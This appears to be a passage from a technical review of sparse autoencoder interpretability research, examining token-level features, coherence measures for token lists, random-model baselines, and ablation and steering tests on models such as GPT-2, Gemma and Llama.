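The encoder stays the same. Each row of the table starts at half the token's lone vector for that layer and then changes during training. Since the table supplies what the token alone would contribute, the features mainly have to describe the effect of context.

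On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the new design matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary SAEs with about 25% fewer active features. Across layers, it reached the ordinary SAE's final quality six to ten times faster. Fewer than 5% of its features fired strongly on any token on its own. The table below compares TopK SAEs with and without the lookup table. The loss figures are the increase in the language model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the original vector.

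| Measure | Ordinary | With lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| Added loss, Pythia 1.4B, layer 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| Added loss, Pythia 1.4B, layer 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| Added loss, Pythia 1.4B, layer 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% |
| Feature complexity, GPT-2 small (1–5) | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Feature consistency, GPT-2 small (1–5) | 3.4 | 4.2 |

The last two rows come from a blind rating of only 20 features per SAE, and the Pythia SAEs had little training. Pythia's embeddings are untied, so its results suggest that token information takes up part of an SAE's dictionary whether or not the language model ties its weights.

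The design has drawbacks. The forum version of *Tokenized SAEs* reports that 10% to 50% of the features in the GPT-2 SAEs never fired usefully, up to twice as many as in ordinary TopK SAEs. The lookup table also triples the SAE's size. A reader asked whether an ordinary SAE with that many extra features would do as well. Dooms and Wilhelm replied that an SAE with about 6,100 features and a lookup table had beaten an ordinary one with about 49,000 features, which has roughly as many vectors in total. However, they had trained the larger SAE on only 130 million tokens and it was still improving, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

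Comparing a vector from a 128-token prompt with every row of the trained table identified the current token 88% to 98% of the time in layers 5 to 10, compared with 35% to 77% for the untrained lone-token vectors. A researcher who wants to know which input token a deeper vector resembles could therefore use such a table instead of the embedding matrix.

Token and context are still hard to separate completely. In an earlier version, Dooms and Wilhelm also removed the token directions from the encoder. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge normally fires on "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge" in the right context, but after this change, features like it tended to stop firing directly on their tokens.

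### Single-token features in six models

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched for a narrower kind of feature, one that responds to a single word and its variants. They examined 3.9 million features from GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. Their main criteria use a feature's 20 top activating tokens:

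- **Gap.** The highest activation v₁ must exceed the second, v₂, by a clear margin: (v₁ − v₂) / v₁ ≥ 0.3.
- **Purity.** At least 60% of the 20 entries must be forms of the same word.
- **Complete word.** The token must start at a word boundary, which excludes most fragments.

Cho and colleagues found 364 features in GPT-2 small that met all three criteria, and 331 of them (91%) were in layer 0. Only one was in layer 8, although Dooms and Wilhelm estimated that over a third of the features in the same SAE reconstruct tokens. The definitions explain much of the difference. Dooms and Wilhelm also counted groups and fragments, while the complete-word rule alone reduced Cho and colleagues' count from 4,227 to 364. Cho and colleagues' gap rule also excludes a feature that fires equally strongly on "told" and "Told". The 364 features are 0.12% of all 294,912 features. Cho and colleagues report 1.48%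 because they divide the total for 12 layers by the size of one layer's dictionary.

The concentration in layer 0 is unsurprising. Bloom's SAEs are trained on the residual stream as it enters a layer, so the layer 0 SAE is close to an embedding SAE, except that its inputs include position vectors and common tokens appear more often in its training data.

The decoder vectors of single-token features had a mean cosine of 0.67 with the input embedding of their top token, compared with 0.39 for other features. The logit lens also ranked that token first for 89% of single-token features and 12% of other features. Cho and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that the features link the embedding space to the unembedding space. But GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its input and output embeddings, so the two measurements are nearly the same.

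Almost no features in the Llama Scope SAEs met these criteria, because converting the SAEs from TopK to JumpReLU had changed their activations. Cho and colleagues therefore selected features for the ablations by comparing each decoder vector with every input embedding. A feature qualified if its highest cosine similarity exceeded 0.2 and its lead over the second highest was in the top 1% for that layer.

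This second method can select at most about 1% of a layer's features, so it can't show how common token features are. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, it selected between 0.92% and 0.99% of the features in six of eight SAE types. Cho and colleagues conclude that the activation function makes little difference there, but the 1% limit would hide most differences.

Counts well below the ceiling are more informative. In Llama, the count fell from 328 features at layer 1 to one at the last layer. In Gemma 2 9B, it fell from 157 in an early layer to 42, then rose to 141 at the last layer. Liu and Deng found the same pattern across layers for input lists in each model.

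Liu and Deng didn't report how early decoder vectors compare with the input embeddings, but the Llama result gives part of that comparison. At layer 1, the decoder vectors of the selected features had a median cosine of 0.65 with the input embeddings of their tokens. Some early decoder vectors in Llama therefore represent input tokens, even though the untied unembedding gives few coherent lists at early layers. This is evidence that tying partly explains the difference between Gemma and Llama.

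### What happens when a feature is deleted

To test whether single-token features affect the model's output, Cho and colleagues subtracted each feature's contribution, z_i d_i, from the residual stream wherever the feature fired. They then ran the remaining layers and recorded the change in the logit of the feature's token. They used 4,096 passages of 128 tokens, with randomly chosen features of similar strength from the same SAE as controls.

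Deleting single-token features lowered their tokens' logits significantly more than deleting controls did in 178 of 208 layer conditions, after correction for the number of tests. In the table, a layer affects later layers if deleting its features significantly changes the logit-lens output in at least one of them. "Rank kept" is the share of features whose token stays within twice its original rank, according to the logit lens at the same layer.

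| Model and SAE family | Layers with lower logits | Layers affecting later ones | Rank kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 25 of 26 | 70.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 68.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | 41 of 42 | 62.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 24 of 26 | 90.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 68.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | 10 of 32 | 97.7% |
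| DeepSeek-R1 8B, Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 95.5% |

Many of the effects are small. With Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 2B, the average drop was 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter, enough to reduce a token's odds by about 23%. Deletions in early layers had little effect on the output but disrupted the following layers 4 to 16 times as much as deletions in late layers did.

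In a tied model, part of the drop comes from the method itself, because the selected decoder vectors resemble e_t and subtracting one directly lowers the score of t. Cho and colleagues checked this in Gemma 2 2B by deleting 315 other features that were equally well aligned with the tokens. The median effect was almost exactly zero, compared with −0.0032 for single-token features, so alignment alone doesn't seem to explain the result. But close matches were scarce, and deleting a control feature has no effect if it isn't active at the tested position.

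Llama provides stronger evidence, because in an untied model most of the drop in the logit should come from later layers. Deleting single-token features at layer 1 lowered the logit by 1.91 on average. Deleting the most similar features outside the single-token group also lowered it, by 1.32, so the effect is not specific to single-token features.

A feature that detects "told" fires when "told" is the current token, but the test measures the score for "told" as the next token. A lower score shows that the feature affects the output, but not that the model needs the feature to understand the word.

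### Differences between SAE families

Llama Scope differs from the other two SAE families in the last two columns of the table. Cho and colleagues call its features locally redundant, meaning other features can supply the same information when one is deleted. In their abstract, they present this as a difference between SAE families on the same base model, but they tested Llama Scope only on Llama 3.1 8B and the DeepSeek model, and the other two families only on Gemma.

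The comparison therefore also mixes tied and untied models. In untied Llama, removing a vector that points along e_t should barely change the logit-lens rank of t in the same layer, even if no other feature carries the same information. So Llama Scope's high scores may reflect the untied embeddings more than redundancy. Repeating the measurement with the input embeddings instead of the unembedding would separate these explanations.

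The comparisons within Gemma avoid this problem. BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest activations across a whole batch, come from a different source than Gemma Scope. Cho and colleagues matched 627 pairs of features for the same token, layer and model. Deleting the BatchTopK feature worsened the token's output rank by 278 places on average, compared with 196 for the Gemma Scope feature, and it disrupted later layers more. The share of features that kept their token's rank was about the same in both sets.

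The choice of SAE mattered much more for some tokens than for others. For tokens from code and mathematics, the features from the two SAEs affected a similar number of later layers in 93% of pairs, compared with only 29% for function words. The token "al", as in "et al.", is an extreme case. At layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, deleting its Gemma Scope feature lowered the logit by 0.38, and deleting its BatchTopK feature lowered it by 2.72.

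Cho and colleagues then compared TopK and JumpReLU SAEs of the same size at layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B. This time the JumpReLU features had the larger effect, at 311 places compared with 200. Since Gemma Scope also uses JumpReLU, the activation function alone would not explain why BatchTopK had the larger effect before. Their main remaining candidate is the training recipe, which includes the amount of training, the lengths of the decoder vectors and any conversion afterwards, but they can't separate its effect from those of the training text or the dictionary size.

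The result depends on the measure, which weakens the case against the activation function. In the same set of SAEs, deleting TopK features usually lowered the logit more than deleting JumpReLU features did. The drop for TopK was 0.152 with 25 active features per token and 0.036 with 100, while the drop for JumpReLU was about 0.04 at every sparsity.

More direct evidence for the recipe comes from two JumpReLU SAEs for the same layer. Deleting a feature typically changed the token's rank by a factor of about 4 in the SAE made by a community developer, but only 1.4 in the one from Gemma Scope. Cho and colleagues suggest that each deletion is smaller in Gemma Scope because its decoder vectors all have length 1.

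### Would another autoencoder find the same group?

A token group may depend as much on the SAE as on the language model, because the features an SAE learns vary with its random starting values. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. The SAEs shared just 30% of their features. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs did.

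SAE training can also align features with the vocabulary. *VASAE* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2026) adds a term to the loss that rewards each decoder vector for pointing towards its nearest token embedding. In layers 0 to 10 of GPT-2 small, 89% to 94% of the resulting features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with some token embedding, and reconstruction was about as good as in a standard SAE. A close match between a feature and a token therefore doesn't prove that the language model uses that direction as a unit.

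Token features don't require a trained language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, automatic explanations of these features scored about as well as explanations of features from the trained models. The random models' features tended to fire on one or a few tokens at every layer, while the trained models' features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. When each occurrence of a token was given a new random vector, the scores fell to near chance. Apparently, a consistent vector for each token is enough to produce features that look interpretable.

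A feature for a group of related words, such as "weeks", "months" and "years", is better evidence of learning than a feature for "told" alone, because related words are no more likely than unrelated ones to be close together in random embeddings. However, whether such a group gets one feature or three depends on the SAE.

Many features in newer models still depend on particular tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) studied top-ranked candidates for reasoning features in models including Gemma 3 4B and 12B. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 30% to 78% of these candidates had more than half their total activation on 30 tokens.

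In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) attribute token features to SAE training, which treats every position as a separate example, rather than to a lack of richer structure in the language model. They added a loss term that encourages some features to stay active across neighbouring tokens. In Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M, the resulting features were better for identifying a text's subject, with little or no loss of grammatical information.

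In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, using either single positions or averages over passages of 32 to 512 tokens from the same text. They took 1,000 random features from each SAE and counted those that responded to a shared concept that no fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could explain. The share was 17.2% for single positions and 34.8% for passage averages. Because the language model and text were the same, the choice of input alone roughly doubled the share of features that represent more than particular tokens. However, averaging hides some of the differences between neighboring tokens, so the two SAEs describe different things.

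## Checking whether a token group is coherent

People can find a theme in almost any ten words, so claiming that a feature's tokens belong together requires a measure, a cut-off and a baseline. Liu and Deng compared 23 candidate measures on an SAE for Gemma 2 9B and chose three that overlapped only moderately. They count a feature as coherent if it passes all three, and they use the number of coherent features to build their depth profiles for Gemma and Llama.

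### Spelling, cosine and entropy

The first measure compares spellings. The Levenshtein distance d(s, t) is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns string s into string t. For the top ten tokens, Liu and Deng average this similarity over all 45 pairs:

1 − d(s, t) / max(|s|, |t|)

Turning "freezer" into "freezing" takes three changes, and the longer word has eight letters, so the similarity is 1 − 3/8, or 0.625.

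This measure misses synonyms that are spelled differently. "Ice", "frost" and "chill" have a mean similarity of only 0.07, which is below all of Liu and Deng's cut-offs (0.14 to 0.19). The unrelated words "state", "stage", "stake" and "stare" have a mean of 0.8 because their spellings are similar. If each of the three synonyms starts with a space and the space counts as a character, their mean rises to 0.22 and they pass every cut-off.

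The second measure is the mean cosine between the embeddings of the same ten tokens. In the toy vocabulary, "ice" and "frost" have a cosine of 0.996, although they share no letters. Adding "the" to the list lowers the mean to 0.78. This measure can detect synonyms, but typical values differ greatly between models. For output lists, the cut-off was 0.29 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.09 in Llama 3.1 8B, so a list with a mean of 0.2 would pass in Llama and fail in Gemma.

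The third measure is the entropy of the 100 highest scores, after a softmax over those scores alone turns them into probabilities p_i:

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

If all 100 scores are equal, the entropy H is ln 100, or about 4.605. If one score is 10 higher than the other 99, H is only 0.05. Low entropy means that a few tokens stand out, but those tokens may be unrelated.

A group of synonyms can fail this test too. If ten synonyms have equal scores and the other 90 tokens have far lower ones, the entropy is about ln 10, or 2.3. That is well above the cut-offs for output lists in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which were 0.61 and 0.55. An entropy of 0.61 corresponds to fewer than two equally strong tokens. The list with "freezer" and "refrigeration" passed because the softmax gave most of the weight to its top token. Its ten highest scores ranged from 75.6 to 65.0, so the first token got about 40,000 times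 as much weight as the tenth.

Entropy also depends on the size of the scores. If the highest score in the example is 1 above the others instead of 10, H rises from 0.05 to 4.595, although the ranking is the same. The final normalisation brings all decoder vectors to a common size, but nothing does this for encoder vectors. The entropy cut-offs for input lists were 4.6048 and 4.6050 in the two Gemma models and 4.598 in Llama, all very close to the maximum.

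For scores this close together, the entropy H is roughly ln 100 − σ²/2, where σ is the standard deviation of the top 100 scores. Doubling the length of an encoder vector doubles σ, so a feature can pass just because its encoder vector is long. Scaling all encoder vectors to the same length before calculating H would prevent this. So would using excess kurtosis instead, because it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

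### How cut-offs shape the headline

Liu and Deng found no gap in the scores separating coherent features from the rest, so they used the medians of a reference layer as cut-offs.

Setting the cut-offs at the medians for Gemma 2 9B largely determines the share of its features that pass all three tests, because half pass each test by definition. If the three measures were independent, 12.5% (0.5³) would pass all three, and if they ranked the features identically, 50% would. The mean rank correlations in Gemma 2 9B were between 0.53 and 0.69, which gives a share of 26% to 31% if the scores follow a joint normal distribution. A set of meaningless directions with similarly correlated scores would give the same result if its own medians were the cut-offs.

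The reported mean of 24.0% for Gemma 2 2B is therefore not an estimate of how many features have a meaning. Liu and Deng tested how much it depends on the cut-offs by moving all three together. At percentile 75, for example, a feature had to be in the top quarter of the reference layer on both similarities and in the lowest quarter on entropy. The table gives the mean share of features that passed, in per cent:

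| Percentile | Gemma 2 2B, output | Gemma 2 9B, output | Llama 3.1 8B, output | Gemma 2 2B, input | Gemma 2 9B, input | Llama 3.1 8B, input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50.4 | 50.5 | 33.4 | 48.8 | 44.9 | 12.5 |
| 40 | 32.3 | 33.7 | 25.8 | 32.2 | 30.8 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 24.0 | 25.6 | 20.8 | 24.7 | 25.2 | 8.9 |
| 60 | 17.9 | 18.9 | 15.4 | 13.3 | 17.3 | 7.2 |
| 75 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 3.2 |

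For output lists in Gemma 2 2B, the share can range from a tenth to a half. Input lists are even more sensitive to the choice of percentile. Moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile cuts their share in Gemma 2 2B almost in half, possibly because so many entropies lie just below the maximum.

The depth profile is much more stable. Liu and Deng ranked the layers by their share of coherent features at each cut-off percentile and compared each ranking with the one at the median. Between the 25th and 75th percentiles, the rank correlation for output lists stayed above 0.95 in all three models. For input lists, it fell as low as 0.72 over that range but was at least 0.88 between the 40th and 60th percentiles. A claim about which layers have more coherent lists is therefore safer than a claim about how many features are coherent. However, the sweep kept the reference layer fixed, so it doesn't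 show how a different reference layer would affect the results.

### A language model as judge

Liu and Deng also used Llama 3 70B Instruct to judge whether lists were coherent. For each model and side, they took eight layers and drew from each 1,000 features that had passed all three tests and 1,000 that had failed all three. They gave Llama each feature's top five tokens, without the scores or test results, and it output yes or no. They instructed it to count a list as coherent if the tokens were variants or translations of one word, or members of a close family such as planets.

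They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Half of the sampled features had passed, so chance agreement was 50%. For output lists in Gemma 2 2B, the judge agreed with the tests on 91.2% of features, which gives a kappa of 0.82. The mean kappa over the three models and two sides was 0.83, with a range of 0.80 to 0.87. Among lists that had failed every test, the judge called about 14% of the output lists in Gemma 2 9B coherent, but only 0.5% of the input lists in Llama.

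The main weakness is that the sample leaves out every feature that passed only one or two tests, and those are the difficult cases. For example, synonyms with different spellings may pass the cosine test but fail the spelling test, so the judge would never be given them. About 37% to 47% of the features at the reference layer have mixed results, by the same bell-curve estimate as before.

Liu and Deng classify all of these as not coherent. If 40% of features are mixed and the judge would call half of them coherent, kappa over all features would be about 0.5 instead of 0.83. The real figure could be higher or lower, and a random sample of features would be enough to estimate it.

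The judge also isn't fully independent of the spelling test, since it is instructed to accept a list of variants of one word as coherent. Its verdict concerns only the list, so ablation is needed to test whether the feature does anything with the tokens.

### Why selected tokens resemble each other

The cosine measure is partly circular. A researcher picks tokens because they match a direction, then measures how well they match each other, so some of the agreement comes from the selection alone.

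Let v be the direction, scaled to length 1, and suppose each selected token has cosine c with it. Each token vector, also scaled to length 1, is then

ê_i = c v + √(1 − c²) n_i

where n_i is a unit vector at right angles to v. The cosine between two of the tokens is

ê_i · ê_j = c² + (1 − c²) n_i · n_j

If the tokens have nothing in common apart from v, n_i · n_j averages zero and the expected cosine between two tokens is c². With c = 0.4, this is 0.16, so a list would pass Llama's output cut-off of 0.09 through selection alone if the same embeddings are used to select the tokens and to measure their cosines. The tokens would need a cosine of 0.54 with v to reach Gemma 2 2B's cut-off of 0.29 this way.

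A researcher can correct for this by removing each token's component along v and comparing what is left. If the mean cosine m is 0.30 and c is 0.4, the mean cosine between the remainders is

(m − c²) / (1 − c²) = 0.14 / 0.84 ≈ 0.17

This remainder measures how much the tokens share beyond the direction v. A group with a remainder of zero can still be meaningful, because the tokens may share only one property, which v may represent. "Deaf" and "loud" in the earlier example have little in common except sound. But when the remainder is zero, the mean cosine provides no evidence beyond c, so the researcher has to check whether c is larger than it would be for an arbitrary direction.

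Measuring the similarity in a different space avoids much of the problem. In an untied model, one can select tokens with the unembedding and compare them using the input embeddings. A tied model has no second matrix, so the comparison has to use word vectors from another model.

### Random directions and shuffled embeddings

Putting random directions through the same procedure shows how similar a group's tokens would be by chance. If GPT-2 small's token vectors were spread evenly in all directions, the ten tokens closest to a random direction would have a cosine similarity of about 0.14 with it and about 0.02 with each other. Real token vectors are clustered and often share a common component, so the baseline is usually higher and has to be measured on the model's actual embedding matrix.

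The pass rate of random directions also helps interpret a test's cut-off. Suppose 5% of random directions pass a test and 24% of features do. Even if every meaningful feature passes, at least 20% of the features must be meaningful, since 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.24. This calculation assumes that meaningless features pass as often as random directions. That assumption is more plausible if the random directions have the same covariance as the feature vectors, which are more common in some parts of the space than in others.

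One way to shuffle the embeddings is to give each token's vector to another, randomly chosen token. The set of vectors stays the same, so every direction selects the same vectors as before, and the mean cosine and the entropy don't change. Only the spelling similarity and the judge's verdict can fall. This shuffle therefore shows how often a list of arbitrary tokens looks coherent.

Testing the cosine measure requires breaking up the vectors themselves, which can be done by shuffling each coordinate separately across the vocabulary. This keeps the distribution of every coordinate but removes the relations between coordinates that make the vectors for "ice" and "frost" similar.

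He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, used another kind of baseline for SAEs trained on the rows of an unembedding matrix. For a pair of tokens such as "bug" and "insect", they collected the top tokens of the features that most favour each one. They trained three SAEs on Qwen3.5-2B with different random seeds and took the tokens on which two of them agreed. The third SAE recovered 72% to 75% of these tokens, while groups from unrelated pairs recovered less than 2%, so the token groups are evidently not accidents of one training run.

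A weighted nearest-neighbour search recovered 43% to 49% of the tokens, so a large part of each group can be found without an SAE. The comparison favours the SAE, because two SAEs trained the same way defined the right answer. It also excludes tokens that only one SAE found, and He and colleagues report that the full groups vary between runs.

They also tested features against information from outside the matrix. Using a dataset of 20 ambiguous words in context, they picked eight features for each sense, based on how much each feature contributed to the word's score in training examples. In new contexts, these features identified the right sense with a balanced accuracy of 89.9% in Qwen3.5-2B, compared with 40.8% when the training labels were shuffled. This is stronger evidence than a list of tokens that looks coherent, because neither spelling nor cosine determined the right answer. It supports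 the features' contributions in context, but it doesn't validate every token in their lists.

### Autoencoders on random transformers

Random directions are an easy baseline for an SAE to beat, since the SAE learns its directions from the vectors of real text. A stricter baseline is an SAE trained in the same way on an untrained language model.

Heap and colleagues used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared SAEs trained on five versions:

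| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Fully randomised | All weights are random, with the mean and variance of the trained ones |
| Randomised except embeddings | The input and output matrices stay as trained |
| Step 0 | The model's actual weights before training |
| Noise control | The trained model receives a new random vector each time a token occurs |

For each SAE, a language model described the texts that activated each of 100 sampled features. A language model was then given passages with marked tokens and had to decide, from the description, whether the marks were in the right places. The randomised models scored close to the trained one on this test.

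The first version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* and described the result as holding across model sizes and layers. The later version makes a narrower claim. It finds the aggregate scores surprisingly similar "under certain conditions" and adds that SAEs on trained models may still learn meaningful features, but the scores can't prove that they do.

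The models did differ on another entropy measure, the entropy of a feature's activation across different tokens. The earlier finding that random models' features stay tied to one or a few tokens comes from this measure.

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, confirms part of this with Pythia 1B. It reports that SAEs on the trained model scored only slightly higher on automated interpretability than SAEs on a random one. The SAEs on the trained model did much better on most tests with known labels, especially on finding single features that match a given concept. Part of that advantage comes from the language model, since a simple classifier on the residual stream, without any SAE, reached 94% accuracy in the trained model and 84% in the random one.

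The closest evidence for embedding SAEs comes from another experiment by Heap and colleagues, who trained SAEs on GloVe, an older set of word vectors, and on Gaussian vectors with the same mean and variance. The GloVe vectors were easier to describe with few features than the Gaussian ones, but the advantage was smaller than for artificial data built from sparse features. Passing either set through an untrained two-layer network made it easier to describe with few features. Reconstructing embedding rows well with few features therefore doesn't show that the model learned those features.

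Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. In one version for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, every decoder vector had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. A language model used descriptions of the features to predict which passages would activate them. Its mean accuracy was 0.88 for this SAE and 0.90 for a normally trained one.

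The restricted vectors are not entirely random, since a vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a meaningful direction. If Gemma's token vectors were evenly spread, the closest of its 256,000 tokens would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with an arbitrary direction, so 0.6 is more than enough to produce a readable token list. The version with completely fixed decoder vectors is a cleaner baseline because its output lists are always those of random directions, even if a description of its activating texts scores well. With one common SAE design, this version explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% after normal training.

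Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known directions, some active far more often than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, almost all of them among the most frequently active. Token groups therefore need checking even when an SAE reconstructs its data well, especially the groups for rare features.

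### A checklist

1. Fix the matrix, the normalisation, the length of the list and the treatment of spaces and capitals before looking at any lists.
2. Merge spelling variants and count the distinct words. A list with one distinct word may be correct, but it isn't a group.
3. Report spelling similarity, mean cosine and entropy separately. Don't require a high spelling similarity when looking for synonyms or translations.
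4. Scale the vectors to a common length before calculating the entropy.
5. Give c² next to the mean cosine, or measure similarity with vectors from another matrix.
6. Put at least 1,000 random directions through the same steps and report what share of them passes each cut-off.
7. Reassign the token vectors at random to see how often arbitrary words pass the spelling test or convince the judge.
8. Give the judge a random sample of features, including borderline ones, mixed with lists from random directions.
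9. Repeat the count with looser and stricter cut-offs and with another reference layer.
10. Train a second SAE with a different seed and, if possible, one on a randomised copy of the model. Check which groups appear in the second SAE but not in the randomised copy.

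## Testing what a feature does by ablation and steering

A coherent token list is only a prediction about what a feature does. It covers the feature's direct effect on the token scores, but not how strongly the feature fires on real text or how the later layers respond.

To test the prediction, a researcher has to change the feature while the model runs. Ablation removes the feature's contribution when the model processes a text on which the feature fires. Steering adds a larger contribution than the text would produce.

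### Removing one feature

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a prompt on which feature i fires, and cut it off at the token where the activation peaks.
2. Run the model. Record the activation z_i at the SAE's layer and the final logit of the listed token t.
3. Run the model again, but subtract z_i d_i from the residual stream at that layer and position. Let the remaining layers run as usual.
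4. Record how much the logit of t has changed.
5. Do the same with a control feature that fires at the same position, and compare the two changes.

Setting z_i to zero and decoding again gives the same result as the subtraction, as long as the SAE's reconstruction error is added back. Without the error term, the second run would also lose everything the SAE failed to reconstruct.

In the toy vocabulary, suppose the stream is (2, 1) and a feature with decoder vector (1, −0.5) has activation 2. Subtracting the feature's contribution, (2, −1), leaves (0, 2). With no later layers and no normalisation, the logit of "ice" falls from 2.2 to 0.4 and that of "dog" rises from 0 to 2. If the activation were only 0.2, removing the feature would lower the logit of "ice" by just 0.18. A fair control therefore has to match the size of the whole contribution, z_i‖d_i‖, not just the length of the decoder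 vector.

### Coherent features against matched ones

Liu and Deng ran this test at eight layers of Gemma 2 9B and eight of Llama 3.1 8B. At each layer they drew 100 features that had passed their three coherence tests. They used the prompt from Neuronpedia on which each feature fires most strongly, and measured the logit of the top token in its decoder list. The control had failed all three tests, fired at the same position, and had a decoder vector within 5% of the same length. Suitable controls existed for 51 to 99 features per layer. The table gives six of the 16 layer conditions:

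| Model and layer | Pairs | Median change, coherent | Median change, control | Coherent feature has larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 5 | 89 | 1.36 | 0.04 | 92% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 20 | 93 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 40 | 83 | 7.13 | 0.03 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 16 | 92 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 24 | 62 | 3.74 | 0.10 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 30 | 51 | 4.64 | 0.09 | 88% |

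Across all 16 conditions, the median logit change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for coherent features and from 0.02 to 0.13 for controls. The coherent feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. If the other logits stay the same, a change of 0.8 alters a token's odds by a factor of about 2.3, and a change of 7.1 by a factor of more than 1,000.

The effects on the listed tokens are clearly real, but the comparison makes them look more exceptional than they are. Both members of a pair are scored on the coherent feature's top token, which there is no reason to expect an arbitrary control to affect. The pairs also don't match in activation. The coherent feature is at its peak on a prompt chosen for it, while the control only has to be active there. All decoder vectors in Gemma Scope have length 1, so requiring equal lengths doesn't rule out any controls. A stricter control would be another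 coherent feature with an equally large contribution and a different token list. Each feature should then move its own top token more than the other's.

Because of how the prompts were chosen, these effects are also close to the largest the features ever have. Cho and colleagues measured much smaller average drops for single-token features in Gemma 2 2B on ordinary passages. Liu and Deng also report absolute changes, so a feature whose removal raised its token's logit would count as a success, even though the list predicts a fall.

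Layer 5 of Gemma needs a separate explanation because many coherent features that early probably recognise the current token. In a tied model, removing such a feature directly lowers that token's score, whether or not the model was going to repeat it. But removal at this layer also changed the prediction as a whole. The median Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output distributions with and without the feature was 0.036, compared with 0.0001 for controls. Plausibly, the later layers lost information about the current token, and the tokens whose probabilities changed most were not the listed ones.

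### The encoder's list needs a different test

Ablation removes what the decoder vector writes. It can't test an encoder list, which predicts the inputs that make the feature fire, because a researcher sets z_i to zero after the encoder has computed it. Liu and Deng acknowledge this and don't test their encoder lists causally. They support these lists with coherence judgments from a language model that had no access to the features' activations.

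A researcher can also test a feature by changing the input. They replace a token in a text with a listed one, rerun the model up to the SAE's layer, and check whether the feature's activation rises. Unlisted tokens of similar frequency can serve as the control.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues did something similar with "dead" features, which had no activating text on Neuronpedia. They took 1,850 such features from Gemma 2 2B and wrote 1,600 prompts for each, using its decoder list and the tokens whose logits rose or fell most when the feature was amplified. Of the residual-stream features, 62% activated on at least one prompt, compared with 9% of those from feed-forward blocks. For most of these revived features, a prompt containing only the beginning-of-text marker and one token was enough. One revived feature at layer 23, whose list was about games and players, fired on a phrase about player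 agency and branching narratives. It is hard to tell how much the lists helped, because some rare features might also fire on arbitrary tokens given 1,600 attempts.

### Choosing features for steering

Steering tests the output list more strictly, since the listed tokens have to appear in text the model writes. It can also be used to push a model towards a topic without labelled examples. People often choose features for this by looking at the texts that activate them. Arad and colleagues argue that this selects many of the wrong features, because the features that describe the input are mostly different from the ones that change the output.

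Their output score takes one run of the model per feature. The prompt is "In my experience,". At the SAE's layer, they add

s · a_max · d_i

to the stream, where a_max is the largest activation of any feature in that context and s is 10. They then find the token from the feature's top 20 that ranks highest in the model's output. With r for its rank and p for its probability, they calculate

P = (1 − r / |V|) p

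and subtract the value of P without the intervention. The rank hardly matters. With Gemma's 256,000 tokens, even a rank of 1,000 lowers P by only 0.4%. The score is in effect the probability that the amplified feature gives to its best-placed token.

This also explains how an early feature can have an output score near zero and still pass the ablation test. Removing it may change a token's logit by more than 1, but if the token's probability is one in a million, both the original and the changed probabilities are too small to noticeably affect the output score.

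The selection rule discards features whose output score falls below a threshold. To test it, Arad and colleagues had Gemma 2 2B and 9B continue 50 neutral openings by up to 20 tokens each and counted the listed tokens per text. For each feature, they chose the steering strength that best balanced this count against fluency. Without selection, the texts contained 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens on average. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of features and raised the average by about 0.4, while a threshold of 0.9 gave an average of 1.1 to 1.4. Discarding the same number of features at random made no difference.

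Much of the gain comes from avoiding early layers. Using only about the last 40% of layers gave an average of about 0.8 without any scores, and adding the threshold raised this to 1.1 to 1.4 as well. The test is also partly circular, because the score and the count both measure whether amplification produces the same 20 tokens.

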